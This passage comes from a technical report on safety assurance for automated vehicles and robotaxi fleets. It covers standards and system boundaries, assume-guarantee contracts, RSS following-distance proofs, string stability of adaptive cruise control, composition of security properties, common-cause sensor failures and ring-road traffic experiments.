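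As a partial remedy, the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) proposes describing the place where the vehicle will actually run, called the target operating domain, as well as the conditions its designers intend it for, called the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might list "urban roads with traffic lights". A target operating domain for a particular city could record that one substation supplies all the traffic lights in a district, which the vehicle's designers would have had no reason to find out.

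### The lane-keeping system and the red X

An automated lane keeping system drives a vehicle on a motorway under stated conditions. While it is on, the driver may attend to something else but must be available to take over when those conditions end. While Britain was consulting on whether to allow such systems, Burton and colleagues searched the regulations, standards, industry guidance and reports of earlier accidents for risks.

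One risk they found was the red X gap. The motorway rules tell drivers to leave a lane marked closed by a red X, but the lane-keeping rules neither covered the sign nor required a car to be able to change lanes. A red X often means that a vehicle has broken down ahead or people are working on the road. Each set of rules made sense by itself. A carmaker could satisfy the vehicle rules, the highway authority could show that its signs worked, and the car could still carry on towards a broken-down vehicle.

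Relying on the driver as a fallback depends on the same missing rule, because the car has to recognise the sign before it can alert the driver to take over in response. A driver who has been reading may also fail to look up in time. The car would presumably still brake for an obstacle it detected, so the gap removes only one layer of protection.

Burton and colleagues also point out that the gap leaves liability unclear. They worry about the surrounding traffic too, because nobody knows how human drivers will react to an automated car passing under a red X, and cars from different manufacturers may behave differently. They suggest rewriting the specification to cover smart motorways and making vehicles consistent across manufacturers. The motorway could also direct the vehicles, for instance by sending them all to the same side of a closed lane, or to opposite sides to open a path for an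 ambulance. But this would need more communication between vehicles and road, which could introduce security weaknesses that make many vehicles fail at once. It would also widen the system and create new interactions to analyse.

This documentary evidence shows a gap between two sets of rules in 2021, but not that any car drove down a closed lane. A 2022 amendment to the United Nations regulation now allows lane-keeping systems to change lanes, but does not require it.

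Reading both sets of rules with the same car in mind was enough to find the gap, without a simulation. Judge and Elahi describe a similar problem in British building regulation before the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. When governments add to regulation piece by piece, regulators' duties can overlap in some areas and leave others uncovered.

### Where guidance documents draw the line

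Most guidance for automated vehicles sets the system boundary around one vehicle or part of one. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, applies to an "item", which is one or more systems that carry out a vehicle function, such as braking. The standard requires safety cases, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

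ISO 26262 also lets a supplier develop an element "out of context", such as a radar for sale to several carmakers. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker that fits the radar has to check those assumptions. This is a good way to handle a boundary because an organisation is responsible for checking every assumption. It works because a carmaker puts the vehicle together, whereas no organisation puts robotaxis, traffic lights and fire engines together into a city in the same way.

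ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It covers the vehicle's intended function within its operational design domain, and treats other road users as people the vehicle might hurt and as conditions it has to handle. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with artificial intelligence inside the vehicle. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described the draft as guidance on using safety-related AI functions in road vehicles.

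ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025), is broader. It covers the whole driving system of level 3 vehicles, which need a driver on call, and level 4 vehicles, which need none within their stated conditions. It also includes activities after deployment. ISO listed it for revision in December 2025.

UL 4600, from the American company Underwriters Laboratories, is meant for autonomous products in any field. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes such standards as generally goal-setting, meaning they state what a safety case must achieve and specify methods only broadly. UL 4600 is therefore well suited to a claim about a whole fleet, but the person writing the safety case has to think of including one.

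York's guidance for a complete autonomous system is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised in July 2026. Its eight stages run from describing the operating context to verifying the finished system. The main argument has one branch for operation inside the defined context and another for when the system leaves it. An operational domain model, York's counterpart to the ODD, makes the assumptions about time, place and conditions explicit. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation within that domain in a setting like a city street, and they ask for evidence that the unlisted remainder is as small as possible. The domain model also links SACE to AMLAS, because it helps to set the context for each machine-learning component.

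SACE covers a system's interactions with other agents, including other autonomous systems. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle make way for emergency services. But SACE does not explicitly cover the added safety implications of several autonomous systems collaborating. It is debatable whether 950 stranded robotaxis are collaborating, since they are competing for the same five assistants, but either way SACE does not require a claim about their combined effect. It also leaves out assurance activities after deployment. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge* does have a separate objective for identifying unsafe interactions with other systems, and researchers have adapted AMLAS for robot swarms.

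| Document | Edition | Where the line falls | Effects on other traffic | Behaviour of a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | A function of one vehicle | Harm that a fault could cause | No claim required |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | The intended function of one vehicle, within its ODD | Harm from the vehicle's behaviour | No claim required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI inside one vehicle | Only through the vehicle's requirements | No claim required |
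| UL 4600 | 2023 | An autonomous product | Claims about other road users required | Left to the author of the case |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025, listed for revision | The driving system of one vehicle | Part of that vehicle's safety | Not named in the scope |
| AMLAS | 2021, with a fuller account in 2025 | One machine-learning component | Only through requirements set elsewhere | No claim required |
| SACE | Version 1.1, 2026 | One autonomous system in its setting | Claims about its own interactions required | Collaborating systems not explicitly covered |

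Judging by their stated scopes, several of the seven require a claim about how a single vehicle affects the people around it, but none requires a claim about how a fleet behaves collectively. A developer could therefore follow all seven and still have no evidence about the backlog.

### The price of a wider boundary

Widening the boundary adds possible interactions faster than it adds parts. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs, and thirty have 435. If Simon is right, engineers can probably ignore most of these pairs, but someone still has to find out which ones.

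Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, warn of a "state explosion", in which analysts collect vast amounts of detail without knowing what matters. For an office robot, analysts could list every object it might meet, down to people's clothing and the texture of the cabinets. Osborne and Hawkins prefer to start with a few broad categories and add detail only when a design decision or a safety analysis shows a need for it. For instance, "moisture" can stay a single category until the designers choose a camera and tyres. After that, they might need to treat a wet lens and a wet floor separately.

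Leaving out too much is risky. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an entry for "walls" is not enough if some of them are translucent, because a laser sensor may not detect those. Osborne and Hawkins offer their approach for review and illustrate it with a robot they are developing, but they do not measure how much the approach misses. It seems a sensible way to decide how much detail to include. It is less helpful for deciding how far beyond the robot to look, since an analysis that starts from a robot's camera and tyres is more likely to find a wet floor than a city-wide queue for assistance.

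Two safety cases can use the term "operational design domain" (ODD) for quite different boundaries, and the shared term can make the difference easy to miss. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of an ODD. One limits it to the conditions for which designers built the system, while another includes everything the system can be exposed to on the road.

Ownership also becomes less clear as the boundary widens. Engineering X's *Concepts and definitions in Systems* notes that complex systems often grow without a single designer. A robotaxi operator can hire more assistants, but it cannot order the city to fit batteries to traffic lights. If the operator's safety case includes a claim that the lights will regain power within an hour, the operator needs evidence from an electricity company that may have no duty to provide it.

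There is no natural place to stop widening a system boundary. Judge and Elahi ask whether the boundary of a dam should include only its immediate surroundings or also the politics of the countries downstream. Cilliers warns that boundaries that become too vague lead to a holism that leaves little to say about anything. Burton and colleagues recommend starting with a provisional scope, widening it when the analysis finds an outside factor that matters, and continuing to check it once the system is in service. This procedure is sound, but it has no rule for when to stop widening the scope.

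Simon's work suggests drawing the system boundary where the links across it are weak over the period that the claim covers. But engineers measure those links mostly on ordinary days, when 1,000 robotaxis sharing five assistants look almost independent.

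## Mathematical results on when guarantees for parts add up

Claims about parts can support a claim about the whole when the parts are weakly linked. They can also do so when the parts are strongly linked, if each claim comes with explicit assumptions about the other parts and those assumptions hold. Computer scientists and control engineers have proved when this works and when it fails. A proof holds only for the model it uses, so its value to a safety case depends on the property it covers and the assumptions behind it.

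### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G that the component gives as long as A holds. In the definitions in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), A and G are sets of behaviours. A behaviour here can be thought of as a complete history of what the system does. A component fulfils its contract if every one of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. By convention, G also includes everything outside A, since a component whose assumption has failed cannot break its contract. The contract for several components together is then:

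G = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ …

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ …) ∪ (everything outside G)

The first line means that the combined system keeps all the guarantees. The second lets one component's guarantee satisfy another's assumption. Behaviours outside G cannot happen if every component fulfils its contract, so the environment need not prevent them. The environment must satisfy only the assumptions that the components' guarantees do not already satisfy.

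Suppose a car's camera reports any obstacle by the time it is 60 metres away, as long as visibility is over 100 metres. Suppose also that the brakes stop the car in time if the report comes at 60 metres or more and the road is dry. The camera's guarantee meets the brakes' first condition, so together the camera and brakes stop the car in time if visibility is over 100 metres and the road is dry.

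The same calculation applies to the invented robotaxi service. The vehicles can keep requests within the assistants' capacity only while most traffic lights have power, so the contract for the whole service must include that assumption. This works only if someone has first written the request rate into the assistants' contract. If that contract contains only "responds within a minute", the calculation can still be completed, but its result will be wrong.

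Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose one robotaxi's contract commits it to leaving a junction if a second robotaxi leaves, and the second's contract commits it to leaving if the first does. Both vehicles fulfil their contracts if neither ever moves. The formula gives the right result here, because the combined contract still includes the assumption that the environment will keep the two from both being stuck. An engineer who only checks each vehicle's assumption against the other's guarantee would miss the problem. Circular arguments can be sound if what each part does next depends only on what the others have done so far.

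Contracts also make it easier to change a system. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) shows that refining the contracts of the parts also refines the contract of the whole, so a carmaker can fit a better radar without redoing the entire argument. *Pacti* (2023) describes the quotient, an operation that works out what a missing part would have to do, given the contract wanted for the whole and the contracts of the existing parts. For the robotaxi service, that part might be a rule that limits how many vehicles can wait for advice at once.

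### A local rule that prevents collisions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, prove that no collisions occur if everyone on the road follows them. The simplest rule concerns a car following another along a single lane. The smallest safe distance between them is:

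d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 29 metres.

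When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ by braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction over a sequence of moments, starting with one when the gap is safe. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop, even if the front car brakes at B. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the rear car stops without touching the front car and waits until it is safe to start. The same reasoning then applies to the next stretch of time.

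On a road with many cars, each car calculates a separate acceleration limit for every other car, then obeys the strictest one. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors chose the rules so that they could be combined. They point out that a small and apparently sensible addition, requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, could produce contradictions, since a car might have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in front. Engineers would then have to analyse all the vehicles together, with a different kind of proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend their proof to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden vehicles. In contract terms, each car's guarantee satisfies the others' assumptions, and induction over time keeps this circular reasoning sound.

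The proof depends on substantial assumptions. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and a car that kept exactly the safe distance may hit it. Setting B to infinity would remove this assumption, but every car would then have to treat the one ahead as already standing still, and the safe distance would rise to about 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. The proof also assumes that the positions and speeds of other road users are known. A separate argument, based on redundancy, deals with sensing errors.

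It also matters that everyone follows the rules. Suppose one car follows a second, which is driving too close to a third and hiding it from view. If the second car moves aside, the first may hit the third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in this case, because the first car was entitled to rely on the second keeping its distance, and the second was not in the crash. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), engineers write each rule for an individual driving scenario, so someone also has to make sure the list covers enough scenarios.

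*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars obeying the rules do not collide longitudinally, which covers following another car but not changing lanes. The proof carries over to code compiled from the model. Machine checking removes doubts about the algebra, but it does not show that real drivers brake as they do in the model.

The rules omit many things a city might care about. For example, the 950 robotaxis stopped at dark junctions in the hypothetical power cut comply with all the rules. The no-collision proof also sets no upper bound on how much a slowdown can grow as it passes from car to car.

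### Stable cars in an unstable line

Consider a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. Each follower obeys the rule:

acceleration = k(gap − h·speed) + c(speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The first term moves the gap towards the distance driven in h seconds, and the second matches the two speeds. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) uses this model with an added standstill distance, which does not affect stability.

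Let v be the follower's speed and u the speed of the car ahead, so that the gap changes at the rate u − v. Differentiating the rule once with respect to time gives:

v″ = k(u − v − h·v′) + c(u′ − v′)

Collecting the terms in v on the left gives:

v″ + (c + kh)v′ + kv = cu′ + ku

The Laplace transform turns each differentiation into multiplication by s. The ratio of the follower's speed variation to that of the car ahead is then:

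G(s) = (cs + k) / (s² + (c + kh)s + k)

A single follower is stable if its speed settles once the car ahead holds a steady speed. That happens when both roots of the denominator have negative real parts, which for this quadratic requires k and c + kh to be positive. If k, c and h are all positive, every car passes this test.

A line of cars has to pass a harder test. Let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall regularly with frequency ω, in radians per second. Setting s = iω gives the gain |G|, the factor by which the follower's swings in speed are larger than those of the car ahead:

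|G|² = (k² + c²ω²) / ((k − ω²)² + (c + kh)²ω²)

The gain is at most 1 when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by ω² leaves:

ω² + k²h² + 2ckh − 2k ≥ 0

Very slow swings, with ω close to zero, are the hardest to satisfy. Dropping ω² and dividing by k gives the condition for all frequencies:

kh² + 2ch ≥ 2

This is the condition for string stability, meaning that a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes back along the line. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) likewise treats string stability separately from the local stability of one car.

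With h = 1 second, k = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the left-hand side is only 1.1. The gain peaks at about 1.056, for swings that take about 35 seconds. With h = 2 seconds and the same k and c, the left-hand side is 2.4, and swings at every frequency shrink. The table shows what happens to a 35-second swing of 1 metre per second in the lead car's speed.

| Follower | Swing with h = 1 s (m/s) | Swing with h = 2 s (m/s) |
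|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 5th | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| 10th | 1.72 | 0.55 |
| 20th | 2.97 | 0.30 |

A test of one car behind another could easily miss this, because an increase of 5.6% looks harmless. The test might also use a frequency at which swings shrink. With h = 1 second, this happens to swings that take less than about 21 seconds, and a ten-second swing loses almost a third of its size at each car.

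Gunter and colleagues simulated nine cars, with k and c both set to 0.5, following a car that suddenly slows down and later speeds up. The followers overshot both changes with a time gap of 0.75 seconds, but with 3.2 seconds each responded more smoothly than the car ahead of it. Their road tests of a production car also pointed to string instability.

The stability of a line of cars can follow from facts about single cars, but knowing that each car is stable is too weak a guarantee. It is sufficient that each car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency. In this model, gains multiply along the line, so regular swings will not grow if every car meets that condition, whatever the cars' order or manufacturer. Gunter and colleagues note that when all the cars behave alike, analyzing one pair is enough to settle whether the line is string stable. A guarantee that each car's gain is at most 1.056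 also composes, but the resulting bound over 20 cars is about 3, which may be too large to be useful.

Lengthening the time gap to achieve string stability reduces the number of vehicles a lane can carry. In this model, with cars 5 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second, doubling the gap from 1 second to 2 cuts lane capacity from about 3,100 vehicles an hour to about 1,700. Keeping the gap at 1 second and raising c to 0.95 would also satisfy the condition, but real engines and brakes respond with a delay. *A Nonlinear Car-following Controller Design Inspired By Human-driving Behaviors* (2022) warns that such effects, which the simple conditions leave out, can shrink the range of suitable settings or even eliminate it. Setting h = 0 makes the left-hand side zero whatever the other settings. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) proves more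 generally that if each car tries to keep a fixed distance and measures only the gap ahead, essentially no linear controller can make the line string stable.

Cars in an unstable line will still brake in time to avoid a crash if they also follow the RSS rules and the assumptions hold. A traffic jam is more likely. But larger swings mean harder braking, and the no-collision proof assumes that no car brakes harder than B.

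### Secure parts that leak when joined

Some properties can fail to hold for a whole system even when every part fully satisfies them. The best-known example is noninterference, a property from computer security. It means that what privileged users do has no effect on what ordinary users can observe. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it for deterministic systems, and Daryl McCullough extended it to systems that make random or other unpredictable choices. For those systems, whatever an ordinary user sees must be compatible with any secret input. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough examined whether such properties carry over to a system built from secure parts.

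An invented example shows how noninterference can fail when modules are connected. Module A holds a secret bit s, such as whether a passenger is going to a hospital. A picks a random bit m and sends it privately to module B, which picks a random bit n and sends it privately back. A then publishes 1 if an odd number of s, m and n are 1, and 0 otherwise. B publishes 1 if exactly one of m and n is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each module is secure on its own. A's published bit reveals nothing about s because m is random and hidden, and B's reveals nothing about m because n is random and hidden. But once the modules are connected, anyone can learn s by comparing the two published bits, which differ exactly when s is 1.

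Contracts do not have this problem because joining components only removes possible behaviours. *Pacti* defines the behaviours of two components together as those that both components allow. If no behaviour of either part breaks a rule, removing some of them cannot create a violation. Noninterference, by contrast, requires certain alternatives to remain possible, so that an observer can't tell which one happened. Joining A and B removes the alternatives that hid the secret. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) proves that security properties of this kind lie outside the standard classification of properties that single behaviours can satisfy or violate, so engineers can't apply the composition principle that Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed for ordinary contracts.

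Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference does compose without feedback, for instance when A sends information to B but receives nothing back. They also give a method for preserving noninterference when there is feedback. In their 1997 paper, they define a stricter condition, the perfect security property, and prove that a system composed of parts with this property also has it. Module A fails this condition because the hidden bit m affects what it publishes.

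Replacing a part with a more detailed version can also break a guarantee. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* finds that feedback and refinement do not generally preserve such properties. If a programmer makes module B always choose n = 0, B still does only what the original design allowed, but it now publishes m. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two systems can each meet the version of noninterference that several practical tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

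These results concern confidentiality, but a safety case makes a claim of a similar form when it states that a car's entertainment system cannot influence its brakes. Separate evidence about each system may not be enough to support that claim if messages pass between them in both directions.

### Failures that coincide

Engineers often combine unreliable channels to make a reliable system. With two-out-of-three voting, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensor channels detect an obstacle. Suppose each channel misses an obstacle with probability p = 0.001. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same obstacle is:

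3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million. If 5% of each channel's misses come from a common cause that affects all three, such as dense fog, this adds 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining independent misses contribute about 2.7 in a million, so the total is about 53 in a million, nearly 18 times the original figure. Adding a fourth or fifth channel with the same weakness would not remove the 50 in a million due to the common cause.

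A given share of common-cause failures matters more when failures are rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a voting argument to support a target of one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion. They allow some dependence between channels, provided that two channels fail together at most c times as often as independent channels would. On that basis, they estimate that engineers could test each channel on about 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion. But if each channel fails once in 100,000 cases and 5% of those failures are shared by all three channels, then all three fail together 500 times as often as the target allows, and c is about 5,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend a much smaller value on physical grounds, arguing for example that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. These are good reasons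 to expect few shared failures, but they do not show that the share is well below 5%.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument much further. The framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In an introductory example, three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them respectively. To allow for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), or about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the failures are independent, voting reduces the combined failure probability to about 11 in a million. Testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the redundant design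 cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

In a second example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, and a black-box test would require about two million faultless trials. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose their numbers for clarity, sometimes at the expense of realism, so the factor of 100 illustrates the method and does not measure what BMW saved.

The saving in test data depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If a common cause also blinded all three sensors in the first example once in 20,000 encounters, the failure probability would rise from 11 to about 61 in a million, yet the 1,000 test encounters would have only about a 5% chance of including such an event. In the simpler case with p = 0.001, shared failures double the risk if they make up just 0.3% of each channel's failures. To rule out a share that large with 95% confidence, the three channels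 would have to face about a million obstacles together without a shared failure. That is about as many as a black-box test would need to show that the whole system fails less than 3 times in a million. Most of the saving therefore has to come from engineers' knowledge of why the sensors fail.

Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. A slippery road can cause the steering control to fail and then weaken the emergency braking meant to deal with that failure. They therefore build a Bayesian network rather than simply multiplying probabilities. The network is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. They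 use track experiments to help choose which influences to include, and they recommend including even a weak one if it affects several channels. They also train the channels on separate data.

To keep the number of experiments manageable, they rely on a statistical principle that a few main factors and simple interactions usually account for most of what happens. This resembles Simon's near-decomposability, and it's the assumption a complexity scientist would question first. One of their own examples, with artificial data, shows why. Engineers who vary one factor at a time over 100 experiments miss the effect of the blocking vehicle's angle. When they vary the factors together, they find it in 96 experiments, along with an interaction between the angle and the car's own speed.

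The framework handles common causes well when engineers can identify them. In the example of the partly blocked lane, the first simulation put the risk at about ten times the entire budget, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane. The evidence is weaker for causes that nobody has identified. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that using different types of sensor can reduce the influence of common factors but often cannot eliminate it, and that engineers can hardly estimate how strongly failures depend on one another when failures are so rare. They therefore also monitor cars on the road. If emergency stops cluster unexpectedly in one area, BMW can switch the system off there, which might limit the damage from a shared failure after it first appears.

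### Properties that compose

| Property | When guarantees for parts add up | What can defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| No behaviour breaks a stated rule, such as "no collisions" | Another part or the environment discharges every assumption, and circular arguments advance in time | A driver who brakes harder than the rules assume |
| Speed disturbances do not grow along a line | Each car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency | Short time gaps, delays in engines and brakes |
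| Observers learn nothing secret | Information flows one way, or each part meets a stricter condition | Feedback between parts, a more detailed design that removes random choices |
| Redundant channels rarely fail together | Failures are independent, or the model includes their common causes | A shared cause behind even 0.3% of failures, if each channel fails once in 1,000 cases |

Engineers can sometimes make guarantees for the parts add up to a guarantee for the whole by choosing a better claim about each part. For example, they can set a limit on a car's gain instead of claiming that the car is stable. However, they cannot derive the better claim mathematically until someone has decided which behaviour of the whole matters.

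## Experiments with groups of road vehicles

The string-stability condition implies that a line of cars can amplify a speed change even when every car in it is stable. Researchers have looked for such collective effects in real traffic, first with human drivers and then with commercial cruise control. They have also used a few automated cars to smooth the traffic around them.

### A jam without a bottleneck

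In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which a traffic jam formed with nothing on the road to cause it. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* describes how 22 cars drove round a 230-metre single-lane circuit at a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave developed and travelled backwards round the circuit, so that some cars almost stopped and others sped up to 40 kilometres an hour to catch the car in front. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam took roughly ten minutes to appear.

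Much of the same team then varied the number of cars. For *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) marked out a 314-metre circuit in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya. Over two days, 52 students took turns driving between 10 and 40 identical cars, with a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour, while a laser scanner tracked every car. On the second day, 25 cars flowed freely, but jams formed in every session with 28 or more, so three extra cars were enough to take the traffic across a threshold. With 28 or 30 cars, smooth and jammed flow both occurred at the same density. After allowing for the lower speed on the circuit, Tadaki and colleagues found that the threshold matched the one on a Japanese expressway.

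On the first day, however, speeds did not become more uneven as the number of cars rose, even with 40 cars on the circuit. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extremely cautious driving and left out that day's data, apart from the warm-up sessions. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the threshold depends on how people drive as well as on the number of cars. The lower end of the threshold is also less certain than the upper end, because it rests on a single session with 25 cars. That session lasted about ten minutes, which is how long the 2008 jam took to appear.

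### Cruise control that amplifies braking

Adaptive cruise control never gets distracted, but the first production car that Gunter and colleagues tested with it, a 2015 electric model, was unstable. Simulated lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) extended the tests to seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, including sudden dips of 6 to 20 miles an hour. The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a car-following model to each car at its shortest and longest following distances.

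All 14 fitted models were string unstable. They have the same form as the model used for the string-stability condition above, with an added sensor delay. Even without the delay, the left-hand side of that condition is between 0.3 and 0.9 with the fitted values, and string stability requires it to be at least 2.

To check this result on the road, the team drove seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest following setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 miles an hour. Each follower slowed more than the one ahead of it. The last dropped below 25 miles an hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over.

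If every car enlarged the dip by the same factor, that factor was about 1.23. The first follower would then have slowed by 7.4 miles an hour when the lead car slowed by 6, which a tester watching only two cars might well accept. But the two-car tests did provide evidence of the instability, because Gunter and colleagues used them to fit the models that predicted it.

The model predicted the size of the effect less reliably. In simulation, the last car slowed only to about 33 miles an hour, so its cruise control would have stayed on. A safety case that used the fitted model to argue that drivers would not have to take over after a small dip in speed would have been wrong for this line of cars.

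The line test covered one car model at one setting, and the finding for the other six models depends on how well the fitted equations describe them. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the systems with human drivers, and they accept that cruise control may still amplify disturbances less than people do. Their results show that these systems did not stop disturbances from growing, but not that they made traffic worse.

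European tests also suggest that adaptive cruise control can make lines of cars unstable. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* reports that in 2018 Makridis and colleagues found that cars with adaptive cruise control had reaction times similar to those of human drivers, and predicted that the systems would therefore harm string stability. In 2020 they released *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, with data on 16 vehicles, 11 of which had commercial adaptive cruise control. The data again led them to doubt that the systems were string stable, though some tests had only two or three cars in a line. They also describe a test in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven partly automated cars in a line on public roads and saw instability, though other traffic occasionally interfered. In 2021, Ciuffo and colleagues confirmed the instability and proposed requirements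 that would make manufacturers prevent it.

The studies differ on whether a longer following distance is enough for stability. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* describes tests in which short time gaps led to instability and longer ones promoted stability. In the American tests, even the longest setting was unstable, although simulated disturbances usually grew more slowly. The studies used different cars and methods, so both results may be correct. Instability was common at short distances in both, and several teams have now measured it independently.

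Newer work tries to design vehicle controls so that disturbances do not grow along the line. In *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), each vehicle uses information from the two vehicles ahead of it. The researchers chose control settings that met a string-stability criterion, then tested a line of four vehicles from a standing start, both in simulation and in a practical experiment. However, a line this short could hide a small instability. If each of the three followers enlarged a disturbance by 5%, it would be only 16% larger by the last vehicle, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

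### One car that calms twenty

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese ring experiment with one car controlled differently from the others. In their first run, 21 cars drove round a 260-metre ring. After a wave had formed, a computer took over one car's speed and held it close to the traffic's average, slowing down only when safety required it. When the car ahead pulled away, the controlled car let a gap open, which then absorbed the next bout of braking. The researchers changed the target speed several times during the run.

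| Period (seconds) | Controlled car | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79–126 | Human driving, wave present | 3.31 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 126–222 | Target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 222–292 | Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 292–347 | Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 347–415 | Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
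| 415–463 | Target 7.5 m/s | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| 463–567 | Human driving | 1.44 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At 7.5 metres per second, the controlled car matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly. Hard braking nearly disappeared, and the cars used 42.5% less fuel than when the wave was present. At 8 metres per second, the car was slightly faster than the traffic, so it repeatedly had to slow down, and the wave came back. The two settings differ by less than 2 kilometres an hour. Testing the controlled car alone could not have shown which setting was better, because that depended on the other 20 cars.

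In a second run, a trained human driver replaced the computer and tried to hold a speed that an observer had calculated. The spread of speeds fell by about half. In a third run, with 22 cars, the computer estimated the average speed from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds. This cut the spread by 55%, but flow fell by 2.5% and a second wave formed, which the controller also damped. The human driver's success suggests that the benefit comes from a style of driving, which automation makes easier to keep up.

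The headline percentages compare the best period under control with the period when the wave was present, and in the first run that best period lasted 55 seconds. The second spell at 7.5 metres per second was less smooth than the first. The evidence that control increases flow is even weaker, because the highest flow in the first run came after the controller had been switched off. The other drivers also had instructions to close any gap, so that they wouldn't smooth out the wave themselves. More patient drivers would leave less for a controlled car to improve. On a ring, the controlled car also meets the same wave repeatedly, whereas on a motorway it would pass through each wave once.

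### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

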